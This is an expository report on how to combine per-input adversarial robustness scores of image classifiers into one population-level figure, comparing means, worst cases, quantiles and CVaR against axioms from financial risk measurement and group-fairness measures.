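# Axioms for population-level robustness measures

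## What does it mean to give a whole data distribution one robustness score?

In machine learning, robustness is the degree to which a model's outputs stay correct when its inputs change slightly. A neural network that classifies images, the standard example, may label a photograph of a truck correctly but fail on a copy with noise too faint for a person to notice, yet tolerate far heavier noise on another photograph. Researchers therefore measure robustness one input at a time. Most then want a single figure for the whole model, so that they can compare two models or hold one to a requirement. A population-level robustness measure is the rule that combines the individual measurements into that figure, for example by taking their average or the worst one. These two rules can rank the same pair of models in opposite orders, so it makes sense to ask what properties a rule should have before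 adopting it.

The *input distribution*, written D, gives the probability of each input, paired with its correct label, when the model is in use. Nobody knows D exactly, so researchers approximate it with a test set. A *perturbation* is a change to an input, such as pixel values chosen by an attacker or noise from a camera sensor. Its size is often measured as the largest change to any single pixel (the L∞ norm), and a *budget* is the largest size under consideration. An *adversarial example* is a perturbed input, within the budget, that the model gets wrong.

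Researchers often call the robustness of a whole model "global", but *A Survey of Neural Network Robustness Assessment in Image Recognition* (Wang, Ai and colleagues, 2024) found no agreed definition of the term. Some authors reserve it for a guarantee that covers every possible input at once. Others score each test input separately and report a statistic of the scores. Population-level measures belong to this second group.

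### Scoring a single input

*Measuring Neural Net Robustness with Constraints* (Bastani et al., 2016) defines a network's pointwise robustness at an input as the smallest ε for which some perturbation of size at most ε changes the predicted label. This distance is a natural score because it is small for inputs near the boundary between two labels and large for inputs far from any boundary.

Computing this distance is hard. Bosman, Berger and colleagues, in *Robustness Distributions in Neural Network Verification*, use a verifier, a program that tries to prove that no perturbation up to a given size can fool the network. They run it repeatedly to narrow a grid of 200 perturbation sizes down to the largest one it can prove safe, which is a lower bound on the true distance. An attack algorithm can provide an upper bound, because the true distance is no greater than the perturbation size of any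 adversarial example it finds.

A robustness score needs a rule for inputs that the model gets wrong before any perturbation. One option is to give them a distance of 0, but Bosman and colleagues leave them out. This choice affects the score more than one might expect.

The second kind of score is blunter. Fix a budget and ask whether the prediction survives every perturbation within it. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness*, write this adversarial robustness at an input x with label y as

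1 − sup 1[h(x + ε) ≠ y],

where h is the classifier, the supremum runs over all perturbations ε in the budget, and the bracketed indicator equals 1 when the prediction is wrong and 0 otherwise. A single successful perturbation brings the score down to 0. Apart from ties at the boundary, the score is 1 exactly when the distance is at least as large as the budget, so anyone who has the distances can work out the 0/1 scores for every budget. The reverse does not hold. An input that barely survives and an input that would survive ten times the budget both score 1.

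The third kind of score is a probability. *Probabilistic robustness* at an input is the chance that the prediction stays correct when the perturbation comes at random from some noise distribution ω:

E[1[h(x + ε) = y]], with ε drawn from ω.

The idea goes back to *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* (2018), which recast verification as estimating the probability of a violation. For a good network that probability may be tiny, and plain random sampling would need an enormous number of draws to find one failure. The paper therefore adapts multi-level splitting, which estimates the probability of a rare event through a chain of less rare ones. Zhao (2025), in *Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning*, argues that the probability of a violation is the more practical quantity for safety-critical systems. That seems right for sensor noise but much less so for an attacker,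 who has no reason to pick perturbations at random.

The distance to the nearest adversarial example does not determine the survival probability. Suppose two photographs each have their nearest adversarial example at distance 2, and the budget is 3. Around the first photograph, wrong answers fill a region so small that random noise hits it once in a million draws. Around the second, they fill a third of the neighbourhood. Both photographs have a 0/1 score of 0, but their survival probabilities are 0.999999 and about 0.67.

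The gap can be just as wide in practice. Wang, Zhang and colleagues tested a ResNet18, a common image classifier, on the CIFAR-10 collection of small photographs. When each pixel could change by up to 4/255 of its range, the average probability of surviving uniform noise was 99.71%, but only 34.91% of inputs survived a ten-step attack. At 16/255, the figures were 97.26% and 0.05%. An attack can miss adversarial examples, so the true attack survival rates may be lower.

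They point out that the noise distribution is rarely known, so their own proposal takes the lowest survival probability over a set of admissible noise distributions. They prove that the resulting average is at least the adversarial figure and at most the probabilistic figure for any noise distribution in the set. If the set contains every distribution within the budget, the average equals the adversarial figure, because a distribution can then put all its weight on the worst perturbation. On the same network at 16/255, with noise that may depend on both the image and its label, the estimate was 76.27%.

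In all three cases, Wang and colleagues define a model's global robustness as the mean of the individual scores over D. The large differences above therefore come entirely from the choice of individual score, which is a separate decision from how to summarize the scores.

### From many scores to one number

For a fixed model and kind of score, the score of an input drawn at random from D is a random variable, R. Its distribution describes how much of the population is fragile and how fragile that part is. A population-level measure, Φ, maps this distribution to a single number. Higher values of R and Φ always mean greater robustness.

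When every score is 0 or 1, the share of 1s determines the whole distribution, so there is little choice in how to summarize it. Distance scores leave far more choice. For example, two hypothetical models might be scored on the same ten inputs, each with probability 1/10. Each score is a distance in arbitrary units, and an input that the model already gets wrong scores 0.

- Model A has distances 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8.
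- Model B has distances 3, 3, 3, 3, 3, 4, 4, 4, 4, 4.

The *mean* is 4.0 for A and 3.5 for B. The *worst case* is the lowest score in the population, here 0 for A and 3 for B. (With infinitely many possible inputs it is the largest number that R reaches or exceeds with probability 1.)

A *quantile* is the score below which a chosen fraction of the inputs falls. Ties and gaps in the scores make this definition ambiguous, so *On the coherence of Expected Shortfall* (Acerbi and Tasche, 2002) distinguishes two versions. The lower 20% quantile is the smallest value v such that at least 20% of inputs score v or less. For model A, 10% of inputs score 0 and 20% score 1 or less, so the lower quantile is 1. The upper quantile requires *more* than 20%, which gives 2. For model B, both versions give 3. This report uses the lower version from here on. In finance, a quantile of losses is called value at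 risk.

Kielhöfer, Bosman and colleagues, in *Robustness Margin*, propose a quantile as the main robustness measure for neural networks. The user chooses a tolerable share of failures, such as 5%, and the measure gives the largest perturbation size that keeps failures within that share. The researchers argue that engineers find it easier to name an acceptable failure rate than an acceptable perturbation size, which is plausible to anyone who has worked with quality thresholds.

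*Conditional value at risk*, or CVaR, is the average score over the worst fraction α of inputs. At α = 20%, the worst two of the ten inputs count, so model A gets (0 + 1)/2 = 0.5 and model B gets 3. At α = 25%, the tail contains two and a half inputs, so the third-worst gets half weight and A's CVaR is (0 + 1 + ½·2)/2.5 = 0.8. Averaging every score at or below the 25% quantile would instead count all three inputs fully and give 1.0. Acerbi and Tasche include this partial weighting in their definition. They also show that CVaR is the same quantity as "expected shortfall", a term common in banking, and that it equals the average of all the quantiles from 0 up to α.

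*Robust accuracy* is the share of inputs that the model classifies correctly under every allowed perturbation. When each input is scored by a distance, this is the share of inputs whose distance is at least the budget. When each input is scored 0 or 1, it is the mean score. At a budget of 3, robust accuracy is 70% for A and 100% for B. At a budget of 5, it is 40% for A and 0% for B.

| Summary | Model A | Model B | Ranked higher |
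|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 4.0 | 3.5 | A |
| Worst case | 0 | 3 | B |
| 20% quantile | 1 | 3 | B |
| CVaR at 20% | 0.5 | 3 | B |
| Robust accuracy, budget 3 | 70% | 100% | B |
| Robust accuracy, budget 5 | 40% | 0% | A |

The models are the same in every row, but each summary gives different weight to very fragile and very sturdy inputs. Model A has some of both, while model B has neither. The comparison also depends on the parameter inside a summary. CVaR at α = 100% is the mean, and it falls towards the worst case as α shrinks. Model B has the higher CVaR until the tail includes about 87% of the inputs, after which model A does.

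The score also depends on how misclassified inputs are counted. Excluding A's zero raises its mean from 4.0 to about 4.4 and its worst case from 0 to 1, so the model looks better because an error was left out.

Bastani and colleagues noticed early on that one number might not be enough, so they reported two. Adversarial frequency is the share of inputs whose distance is at most some threshold. Adversarial severity is the average distance among those inputs, with a smaller average meaning worse failures. With a threshold of 3.5 in the example, model A fails on 40% of inputs and B on 50%, so A does better on frequency. But A's failures have an average distance of 1.5, against 3 for B, so B does better on severity. Bastani and colleagues regard frequency as typically more important and would use severity to separate networks with similar frequencies. This preference is reasonable, but it doesn't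 settle how much extra frequency is worth accepting for an improvement in severity.

### Scores and losses

Most of the theory about such summaries comes from finance, where the quantity of interest is a loss and a larger number is bad news. A risk measure, written ρ, takes the distribution of a loss and returns a number, with higher meaning worse. *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations* (2024) carries this convention over to machine learning. To move between the two settings, turn each score into a loss by changing its sign, apply ρ, and change the sign of the result:

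Φ(R) = −ρ(−R).

For example, Model A's distances become the losses 0, −1, −2 and so on down to −8. The worst 20% are the two highest losses, 0 and −1, which average −0.5. Changing the sign gives 0.5, the CVaR in the table.

Finance papers use a variant with one fewer minus sign. Herdegen, Khan and Munari (2024) apply the risk measure directly to a financial position in *Risk, utility and sensitivity to large losses*. High values of a position are already good, so only the output needs a change of sign. They call the result a utility functional, and Φ plays the same role for robustness.

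The change of sign leaves some properties alone and turns others upside down. If one model scores at least as high as another on every input, its losses are at least as low, so a ρ that never rises when losses fall gives a Φ that never falls when scores rise. Convexity does turn over. A risk measure is convex if, for any two loss profiles L₁ and L₂ and any weight λ between 0 and 1,

ρ(λL₁ + (1 − λ)L₂) ≤ λρ(L₁) + (1 − λ)ρ(L₂).

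Put L₁ = −R₁ and L₂ = −R₂, then multiply both sides by −1. The inequality reverses:

Φ(λR₁ + (1 − λ)R₂) ≥ λΦ(R₁) + (1 − λ)Φ(R₂).

Convexity for losses and concavity for scores are the same requirement with the sign reversed. *Dynamic monetary risk measures for bounded discrete-time processes* defines a risk measure as convex when its negative is a concave utility functional.

### Disagreement among real networks

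The reversals in the ten-input example also occur in networks that researchers routinely use. Bosman and colleagues computed distances for 12 classifiers of handwritten digits. At a budget of 0.012, a common choice in earlier work, the network they label "net" had a robust accuracy of 100% on the training images and the network "relu_4_1024" had 93%. At 0.04 the order reversed, with 49% for net and 66% for relu_4_1024. Across the 12 networks, they found no clear relationship between the minimum distance and the median. For example, relu_4_1024 had a rather low minimum but the highest median.

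Kielhöfer and colleagues chose the same two networks for a follow-up because relu_4_1024 has the largest average distance in the group and net has the largest minimum. They found the two equally robust on their own measure, the 5% quantile. The ranking therefore depends on whether the score is the mean, the minimum or a low quantile.

One response is to stop summarising the distribution with a single score. Huang (2026), in *A Measure-Geometric Theory of Robustness in Machine Learning*, objects that margins, distances, robust accuracies and attack success rates each record only one projection of a richer structure. Two models with the same score can fail on different inputs. Kielhöfer and colleagues accept that the full distribution is more informative but prefer a single value for comparing networks directly. Their preference is reasonable, since a buyer choosing between two networks, or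 a regulator setting a minimum, needs some rule for turning the distributions into a decision.

If people choose the scoring rule after seeing the scores, they can pick one that makes a particular model win. Axioms let people debate the rule beforehand in general terms, for example by asking whether a model that does at least as well as another on every input should ever get a lower score.

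## What do the five axioms say, and where do they come from?

An axiom here is a condition that the rule Φ must meet for every possible set of scores. The five axioms are law invariance, monotonicity, normalisation, convexity and translation equivariance. Mathematicians working on finance assembled them around 2000 to decide how much capital a bank should hold against possible losses. Nobody in machine learning seems to have proposed exactly this list for robustness scores. Some of the original reasons for the axioms apply unchanged to robustness scores, but others depend on a bank being able to add cash to a position.

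### The formal statements

So far Φ has acted on the distribution of scores, which already assumes law invariance. Stating that assumption as an axiom requires Φ to act on the *score profile*, which records each input's score. In the table, R₁ and R₂ are the profiles of two models on the same inputs, L₁ and L₂ are two loss profiles, c is any constant and λ is any weight between 0 and 1.

| Axiom | Risk measure ρ | Robustness measure Φ | In terms of models and inputs |
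|---|---|---|---|
| Law invariance | If L₁ and L₂ have the same distribution, ρ(L₁) = ρ(L₂) | If R₁ and R₂ have the same distribution, Φ(R₁) = Φ(R₂) | Two models with the same spread of scores get the same number, even if they are fragile on different inputs. |
| Monotonicity | If L₁ ≤ L₂ on every input, ρ(L₁) ≤ ρ(L₂) | If R₁ ≥ R₂ on every input, Φ(R₁) ≥ Φ(R₂) | A model that scores at least as well on every input gets at least as high a number. |
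| Normalisation | ρ(0) = 0 | Φ(0) = 0 | A model that scores zero on every input gets zero. |
| Convexity | ρ(λL₁ + (1 − λ)L₂) ≤ λρ(L₁) + (1 − λ)ρ(L₂) | Φ(λR₁ + (1 − λ)R₂) ≥ λΦ(R₁) + (1 − λ)Φ(R₂) | If two models' scores are averaged input by input, the resulting profile gets at least the average of the two models' numbers. |
| Translation equivariance | ρ(L + c) = ρ(L) + c | Φ(R + c) = Φ(R) + c | If every input's score rises by c, the number rises by c. |

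The third column follows from the second through Φ(R) = −ρ(−R). For translation equivariance the steps are

Φ(R + c) = −ρ(−R − c) = −(ρ(−R) − c) = Φ(R) + c.

Model A from the ten-input example had a CVaR of 0.5 at the 20% level. Adding 1 to all its distances makes the two lowest 1 and 2, which average 1.5, so the CVaR also rises by 1. Finance papers usually call this property translation invariance or cash invariance. "Equivariance" is the better word, because the CVaR changes by the same amount as the distances.

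Convexity is the least intuitive of the five axioms. Suppose one model scores 0 and 4 on two inputs and another scores 4 and 0, so each has a worst case of 0. Averaging their scores on each input gives 2 and 2. The worst case is then 2, which is above the average of the two original worst cases, as the axiom requires. The averaged scores need not belong to any model that someone could build.

### Coherent and convex risk measures

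Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues (1999), in *Coherent Measures of Risk*, set out four properties that a measure of financial risk ought to have. They used them to examine methods already in use, including the margin system SPAN, the rules of American securities regulators, and quantile-based methods. They called a measure with all four properties *coherent*. Two of the properties are monotonicity and translation equivariance. The other two, written for losses, are

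- subadditivity: ρ(L₁ + L₂) ≤ ρ(L₁) + ρ(L₂);
- positive homogeneity: ρ(λL) = λρ(L) for every λ ≥ 0.

Subadditivity means that a bank with two trading desks needs no more capital than the desks would need as separate firms. Positive homogeneity means that doubling a position doubles the capital it needs.

Convexity is missing from the list, but these two properties imply it. Apply subadditivity to λL₁ and (1 − λ)L₂, then use positive homogeneity to take out the weights:

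ρ(λL₁ + (1 − λ)L₂) ≤ ρ(λL₁) + ρ((1 − λ)L₂) = λρ(L₁) + (1 − λ)ρ(L₂).

Conversely, if ρ is convex and positively homogeneous, then it is subadditive, because ρ(L₁ + L₂) = 2ρ(½L₁ + ½L₂) ≤ ρ(L₁) + ρ(L₂). A measure is therefore coherent exactly when it is monotone, translation equivariant, convex and positively homogeneous.

Föllmer and Schied (2002), in *Convex measures of risk and trading constraints*, soon objected to positive homogeneity because risk can grow faster than the size of a position. An investor with a very large holding may be unable to sell it quickly at the going price, so ten times the holding can carry more than ten times the risk. They replaced positive homogeneity and subadditivity with the weaker requirement of convexity, and kept monotonicity and translation equivariance. A measure that satisfies these three axioms is called a *convex risk measure*. Convex risk measures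 include all the coherent measures and some that are not coherent. Frittelli and Rosazza Gianin (2002), in *Putting order in risk measures*, arrived at convex risk measures independently and connected them to pricing rules.

The change also explains why normalisation needs its own axiom. Positive homogeneity with λ = 0 gives ρ(0) = 0, so every coherent measure is normalised, but a convex one may not be. For example, ρ(L) = E[L] + 5 is monotone, convex and translation equivariant, but ρ(0) = 5. Föllmer and Schied add ρ(0) = 0 when they interpret ρ as a margin requirement, the least capital that makes a position acceptable. Their later *Convex and coherent risk measures* uses a still wider class, the *monetary* risk measures, which are monotone, translation equivariant and finite at zero. This class includes value at risk, which is not convex.

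One of their examples shows how much depends on positive homogeneity. Accept a loss profile L if the average of e^L is at most 1, and let ρ(L) be the smallest amount m that has to come off every loss to make the profile acceptable. Solving for m gives

ρ(L) = log E[e^L], and so Φ(R) = −log E[e^(−R)].

This is the *entropic* risk measure. It meets all five axioms but is not positively homogeneous. In the ten-input example, it gives 1.83 for model A and 3.38 for model B, so B ranks higher. If the same distances are recorded in a unit ten times as large, A's run from 0 to 0.8 and B's are 0.3 and 0.4. The measure then gives 0.370 for A and 0.349 for B, so A ranks higher.

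Neither model has changed. The problem could easily arise in practice, because researchers write pixel values on different scales, sometimes from 0 to 1 and sometimes from 0 to 255. A positively homogeneous measure avoids it, because changing the unit multiplies every model's number by the same factor. The entropic measure can be repaired by putting a constant in the exponent and adjusting it with the unit, but somebody has to choose the constant. The liquidity argument for dropping positive homogeneity has no obvious counterpart for distances, so leaving the property out of the five axioms is harder to defend for robustness than for finance.

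### Adding law invariance

A coherent measure may depend on which scenarios produce the losses. Suppose five of the ten inputs are night photographs and five are day photographs, and let Φ be the lower of the two group averages, which corresponds to a coherent ρ. If model A's five lowest distances all belong to night photographs, the night average is 2 and the day average is 6, so Φ is 2. If the same ten distances are rearranged so that the night photographs have 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8, both averages are 4, so Φ is 4.

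*On Law Invariant Coherent Risk Measures* (Kusuoka, 2001) rules out such measures by adding law invariance to coherence. The motive is mathematical, because the restriction makes it possible to describe every measure in the class using CVaR.

There is also a practical reason to require law invariance: an analyst can estimate the distribution of losses from a sample, and a law-invariant measure needs nothing else. *Risk Aversion and Coherent Risk Measures* shows how to estimate spectral measures, which are weighted averages of quantiles that put the most weight on the worst outcomes, from N independent observations. The estimator is itself coherent for any fixed N, and it converges to the true value as N grows. A test set supplies such a sample, with one robustness score for each input.

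Combining Kusuoka's condition with the work on convex measures gives the class that the five axioms define, the normalised, law-invariant convex risk measures.

### A deposit for robots

Majumdar and Pavone (2017) applied the axioms to robotics in *How Should a Robot Assess Risk?*. They considered both common ways of summarising a robot's costs, the average and the worst case, inadequate. Knowing that a self-driving car does not crash on average would not reassure a passenger, and a car designed around the worst case would never drive at all. They wanted principles for choosing a measure between the two.

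Their argument uses a fictional Robot Certification Agency. Before a robot goes into service, its owner must deposit enough money to satisfy the agency that the owner can cover repairs, crashes, fuel and other costs. The risk ρ(Z) of a random cost Z is the size of this deposit. They therefore assume that all costs are in money. They then propose six axioms.

- *Monotonicity.* If one car costs at least as much as another in every kind of weather, its deposit must be at least as large.
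- *Translation invariance.* A fixed charge of c on top of the random costs adds c to the deposit.
- *Positive homogeneity.* Multiplying all costs by a constant multiplies the deposit by it, since this only changes the currency.
- *Subadditivity.* Running two robots together needs no larger a deposit than running them separately, because one may make up for the other's failure.
- *Comonotone additivity.* If two costs always rise and fall together, neither offsets the other, so the joint deposit equals the sum of the separate ones.
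- *Law invariance.* Suppose sun and rain are equally likely. A robot that costs 1 in sun and 10 in rain needs the same deposit as one that costs 10 in sun and 1 in rain.

Any measure that satisfies these six axioms also satisfies the five in the table, because positive homogeneity implies normalisation, and together with subadditivity it implies convexity. Majumdar and Pavone's list is stricter, since the entropic measure satisfies the five but not all six. The mean, the worst case and CVaR satisfy all six, while value at risk fails subadditivity.

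They are also too harsh on a popular rule in robotics, the mean cost plus a multiple of the variance, when they say it satisfies only law invariance. The rule is also translation equivariant, because adding c to every cost raises the mean by c and doesn't change the variance, and it is normalised and convex. Of the five axioms in the table, it fails only monotonicity, though that failure is serious.

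Majumdar and Pavone are less sure of subadditivity and comonotone additivity than of the other four. They consider a humanoid robot that gets one penalty for leaning and another for looking away from its target. The robot cannot lean on one occasion and look away on another, so it is unclear what the sum of two separate risks would mean. They leave open whether tasks like this need different axioms.

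The same difficulty arises with robustness scores, and may be worse. The repair bills of two robots working side by side add up, but the sum of two classifiers' distances to their nearest adversarial examples has no obvious meaning. The average of the two distances at least stays on the original scale, which is a reason to state the axiom for robustness as convexity rather than subadditivity.

### Risk measures applied to robustness scores

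Majumdar and Pavone worked with costs, whereas *STL Robustness Risk over Discrete-Time Stochastic Processes* (Lindemann, Matni and Pappas, 2022) applies risk measures to robustness itself. It uses *signal temporal logic* (STL), a formal language for requirements on behaviour over time, such as "between 5 and 25 seconds, always stay at least 1 metre from region D". Engineers want to know whether a trajectory meets such a requirement and by how much, so they measure its distance from the nearest trajectory that violates it.

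When the environment is uncertain, this distance is a random variable. Write it as R. Lindemann and colleagues define the *robustness risk* of the system as

ρ(−R),

where ρ is whatever risk measure the user chooses. This is −Φ(R), so the definition matches the population-level measure used for classifiers, with random trajectories in place of random inputs. The two settings even share the problem of how to score failures. A trajectory that violates the requirement gets a distance of 0, however badly it does so. Lindemann and colleagues considered a signed distance that goes below zero and rejected it, because the negative part measures how robustly the trajectory satisfies the *opposite* requirement, which isn't what they were after.

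The exact distance is usually too hard to compute, so they build a score that is easier to compute from the parts of the requirement. For instance, the score for "avoid C and avoid D" is the lower of the scores for avoiding each one. This score never exceeds the true distance. Its negative is therefore at least −R on every trajectory, so applying any monotone ρ to it gives an upper bound on the robustness risk. In an appendix, they list the same six properties as Majumdar and Pavone, but this result needs only monotonicity.

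If Φ is monotone, applying it to a verifier's lower bounds on a neural network's distances gives a lower bound on the network's true robustness score.

Lindemann and colleagues tested their method on six planned routes for a hospital robot that must make two deliveries while avoiding two areas where people may be working. The positions of these areas were uncertain. They computed bounds on value at risk from 6,500 simulated runs per route, and these bounds hold with at least 99.9% probability. With the signs changed so that higher scores mean greater robustness, the bounds on the 5% quantile were about 0.25 for routes 4, 5 and 6, so the three routes were hard to distinguish. The bounds on the 2.5% quantile were 0.19, 0.149 and 0.249, respectively, so route 6 was clearly the safest. Value at risk was convenient because quantiles are easy to bound from samples, but it is not convex, so the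 experiment does not support the convexity axiom.

Machine learning researchers have tended to adopt a particular risk measure, such as Kielhöfer and colleagues' quantile or Wang and colleagues' mean, without asking which axioms it satisfies. *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations* comes closest to the finance literature, but it studies a model's losses on subpopulations rather than distances to adversarial examples.

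"Robust" has two meanings here. Majumdar and Pavone explain that a coherent risk measure equals the worst expected cost over some set of probability distributions, a property known as *distributional robustness*. For a classifier, this means robustness to uncertainty about which inputs will turn up, while the individual score R measures robustness to perturbations of a single input. A coherent measure applied to R guards against both.

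### Which reasons survive the move

The argument for monotonicity carries over directly from finance to robustness. A position that pays more in every scenario is less risky, and a model that withstands larger perturbations on every input is more robust. The data argument for law invariance also carries over, since researchers estimate robustness from a sample of inputs. Whether they should ignore *which* inputs are fragile is a separate question.

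Translation equivariance is the axiom that depends most on the financial setting. A bank can add 10 million in cash to a position and lower its risk by exactly that amount, but an engineer can't simply add one unit of distance to every input. Another reading comes from Föllmer and Schied, who show that a convex risk measure gives the smallest amount of cash that would make a position acceptable. With the signs changed, Φ(R) is the largest amount that one could subtract from every score and still have an acceptable profile. If a buyer requires a CVaR of at least 2 at the 20% level, model B, with a CVaR of 3, could lose 1 unit of distance on every input and still pass, while model A, with 0.5, is 1.5 units short.

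A uniform loss of distance also has a physical meaning. Suppose a badly calibrated camera alters every image by a perturbation of size δ. If an input's nearest adversarial example was at distance R, with R larger than δ, the altered input is still at least R − δ away from that example. The margin to spare is a cautious estimate of how much miscalibration the model can tolerate. This interpretation doesn't extend to survival probabilities, because subtracting a constant from every input's probability corresponds to no particular event.

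In finance, normalisation means that an empty position needs no capital. For distances, a model scores zero on every input if each one is either misclassified or exactly on the decision boundary, so zero is a natural overall score for it.

The usual defence of convexity is based on diversification. An investor can put half their money in each of two funds, and the axiom ensures that this mix never looks riskier than the average of the two. This defence does not carry over to networks, because nobody deploys half of one network's distance and half of another's. A stronger defence here comes from *The Axiomatic Approach to Risk Measures for Capital Determination* (Föllmer and Weber, 2015), which connects convexity with aversion to model risk, the danger that the assumed probabilities are wrong. That worry applies just as well to a test set that may not resemble the inputs a classifier will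 meet in use.

Lindemann and colleagues suggest applying an increasing cost function to the distances before applying ρ, so that low robustness has a high cost. If someone can put a monetary cost on a fragile input, the agency's deposit makes sense again. But the cost function is usually curved, because going from a distance of 0 to 1 matters more than going from 7 to 8. Adding 1 to every distance then no longer changes the final number by 1, so translation equivariance holds for the costs but not for the distances.

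## Should it matter which inputs fail, or only how many and how badly?

Under law invariance, a model's overall number depends on how many inputs are fragile and how fragile they are, but not on which ones they are. On a test set of N equally weighted inputs this becomes a simple condition. Two score profiles have the same distribution exactly when every value occurs equally often in both, which makes one a reordering of the other. Law invariance therefore means that

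Φ(R_σ(1), …, R_σ(N)) = Φ(R_1, …, R_N)

for every reordering σ, an equivalence noted by Shen, Van Oosten and Wang (2024), in *Partial Law Invariance and Risk Measures*. A model that scores 0, 2 and 5 on three photographs gets the same number as one that scores 5, 0 and 2. *On the Coherent Risk Measure Representations in the Discrete Probability Spaces* (2014) calls a coherent measure with this property a natural risk statistic.

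The equivalence can fail when the weights are unequal. Suppose the three photographs have probabilities 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. The profiles (0, 4, 4) and (4, 0, 0) both give a score of 0 half the time and 4 half the time, so the measure must give them the same number, even though neither is a reordering of the other.

### Reasons to ignore which inputs fail

Shen and colleagues regard law invariance as the property that makes risk measures usable in practice, because it connects them to statistics. Since a sample of scores is enough, two laboratories can each test a model on their own sample of photographs from D and publish a histogram of distances. A buyer can then compare the two models from the histograms alone.

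Group labels are also often missing. Few image collections record the age or ethnicity of the people in them, and the law may restrict collecting such data. The survey *Risk-Adaptive Approaches to Stochastic Optimization* (2022) points out that applying a risk measure to the losses of all individuals can make a classifier's performance more even across groups when group membership is unknown, because it controls the worst losses whichever group they occur in.

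Labels also leave room for manipulation. A vendor who tries enough ways of dividing up the test set will probably find one that makes a model look even-handed. This can't happen with a law-invariant measure, because its value doesn't depend on how the test set is divided.

### Two models with the same scores

Suppose two models, C and D, are tested on 1,000 photographs from a car's camera, 100 of which show pedestrians. Each model fails on 50 photographs, with a distance of 0, and has a distance of 4 on the other 950. Model C fails on 5 of the pedestrian photographs and 45 of the others. Model D's failures are all on pedestrian photographs, so it fails on half of them.

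Every law-invariant measure gives models C and D the same score, even though almost any pedestrian would rather cross the road in front of C. Both models have a mean of 3.8, a worst case of 0 and a CVaR of 2.0 at the 10% level.

The same figures could describe a face-recognition system, with the 100 photographs showing members of one ethnic group. The objection to D would then be that one group bears all the failures. Missing a pedestrian is worse than missing a traffic cone, but failing to recognise a person is equally bad whichever group they belong to. A remedy for the pedestrian problem may therefore do nothing for the face-recognition problem.

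### Putting severity into the score

One way to keep law invariance is to make each input's score reflect the consequences of failing on that input. The measure then doesn't need to include which photograph a score came from, because the score already accounts for whatever matters about the photograph.

Halving every pedestrian distance, so that pedestrians need twice the margin to get the same score, makes D, the more dangerous model, rank higher. Distances of 0 stay at 0, so the change lowers only the scores of pedestrian photographs that the model handles well, and C has more of those. C's mean falls to 3.61 and D's to 3.70.

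A better method sets a required distance, say 4, multiplies any shortfall by a severity factor, say 10 for pedestrians and 1 for everything else, and uses the negative of this weighted shortfall as the score. The mean score is then −0.38 for C and −2.0 for D, correctly ranking C above D. Law invariance holds for the new scores, but the result now depends on which of the original distances belong to pedestrians. Whoever uses this method has to justify the factor of 10, but the choice is explicit.

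This works for pedestrians because an engineer can decide before testing that they matter more. It fails for the face-recognition system, where every person should have the same severity factor. If that factor is 1, both models score −0.2. The unfairness depends on how failures are distributed across people, which can't be measured by scoring each photograph separately.

### Measuring within groups, then across them

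Williamson and Menon (2019), in *Fairness risk measures*, treat the average loss in each group as a value of a random variable, with the group's share of the population as its probability, and apply a risk measure to that variable. They call the result a fairness risk measure if it satisfies seven axioms. These include all five of the axioms examined here, since their positive homogeneity condition includes normalisation. The other requirements are a technical continuity condition and *aversity*, which rules out the plain mean by requiring the measure to be strictly worse than the overall average loss whenever the groups' average losses differ.

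Williamson and Menon keep law invariance on their list, but apply it to groups instead of individuals. They argue that a fairness measure should depend only on how losses are spread across groups, not on the groups' identities. That is convincing for ethnic groups but wrong for pedestrians and traffic cones, because with equal group weights a model could swap its failures on cones for failures on pedestrians without changing the measured fairness. Williamson and Menon also allow unequal weights, such as 0.9 for one group and 0.1 for another, which lets the user give some groups more importance.

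Their main example is CVaR across groups. *PAC-Bayesian Bounds on Constrained f-Entropic Risk Measures* (2025) expresses it as the worst average obtainable by reweighting the groups, if no group may get more than 1/α times its usual weight. At α = 100%, no reweighting is possible and the result is the ordinary average. As α shrinks, the result approaches the worst group's score, which Williamson and Menon connect with John Rawls's principle of judging a society by its worst-off members. *Multi-Group Fairness Evaluation via Conditional Value-at-Risk Testing* (2023) applies CVaR to the gaps between groups, so its measure ranges from the average gap to the largest.

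For models C and D, let the two groups be pedestrian photographs and all others. Model C averages 3.8 in both groups, while model D averages 2.0 on pedestrian photographs and 4.0 on the rest.

| Rule for combining the two group averages | Model C | Model D |
|---|---|---|
| Average, weighted by population share | 3.8 | 3.8 |
| CVaR at 50%, weighted by population share | 3.8 | 3.6 |
| Average, with equal group weights | 3.8 | 3.0 |
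| Worst group | 3.8 | 2.0 |

The first row is the ordinary mean again, so dividing the inputs into groups changes nothing by itself. The rule for combining the groups has to favour the weaker group, through the rule's weights or its shape.

Dentcheva and Tian (2026), in *Fairness in Multi-Class Multi-Group Classification Problems via Contextual Coherent Risk Measures*, add a further level. They apply one risk measure to the losses of each group within each class of object, a second across the groups in a class, and a third across the classes. *Risk-averse Fair Multi-class Classification* (2025) uses the same construction. For two groups with population shares π₁ and π₂, one of their rules for combining scores is

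π₁Φ₁ + π₂Φ₂ − κπ₁π₂|Φ₁ − Φ₂|,

where κ, between 0 and 1, sets the penalty for a gap between the groups. With κ = 1, model D gets 3.8 − 0.1 × 0.9 × 2 = 3.62. If pedestrians appeared in only 1% of photographs, the same gap would cost less than 0.02. Population shares therefore give little protection to small groups, which are often the ones that need it.

Dentcheva and Tian prove that if the measures at all three levels are coherent, the combined measure is convex, monotone, positively homogeneous and translation equivariant. For example, translation equivariance holds because adding a to every loss adds a to each group's number, then to each class's number, and then to the total. Of the five axioms, only law invariance is missing from the result. *Fair Risk Optimization of Distributed Systems* (2025) proves law invariance for a similar two-level measure, but there each loss stays attached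 to its own unit of the system. For photographs, this would mean that scores can be swapped within a group but not between groups.

That seems the right amount of law invariance to keep, provided that the groups are well chosen, which is hard. If a test set has equal numbers of adult and child pedestrians, by day and by night in equal proportions, a model that fails on every child at night and every adult by day will fail on half of the children, half of the adults, half of the night photographs and half of the day photographs. Checking one attribute at a time would reveal no difference between the groups. Dentcheva and Tian discuss this problem and include combinations such as sex with race among their groups. They also discuss the complaint that equal results for groups can hide arbitrary treatment of the individuals in them. Using a tail measure within each group, instead of the mean,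 partly addresses that complaint.

However, finer groups contain fewer inputs. Dentcheva and Tian warn that a ratio of 0.85 between the worst and best groups' rates of correct detection may reveal a serious problem in 10,000 samples but mean nothing in 50. Taking the worst of many groups makes this problem worse. If a model fails on exactly 5% of inputs in each of 20 groups, and the test set has 50 photographs per group, there is about a 54% chance that at least one group will show a failure rate of 12% or more.

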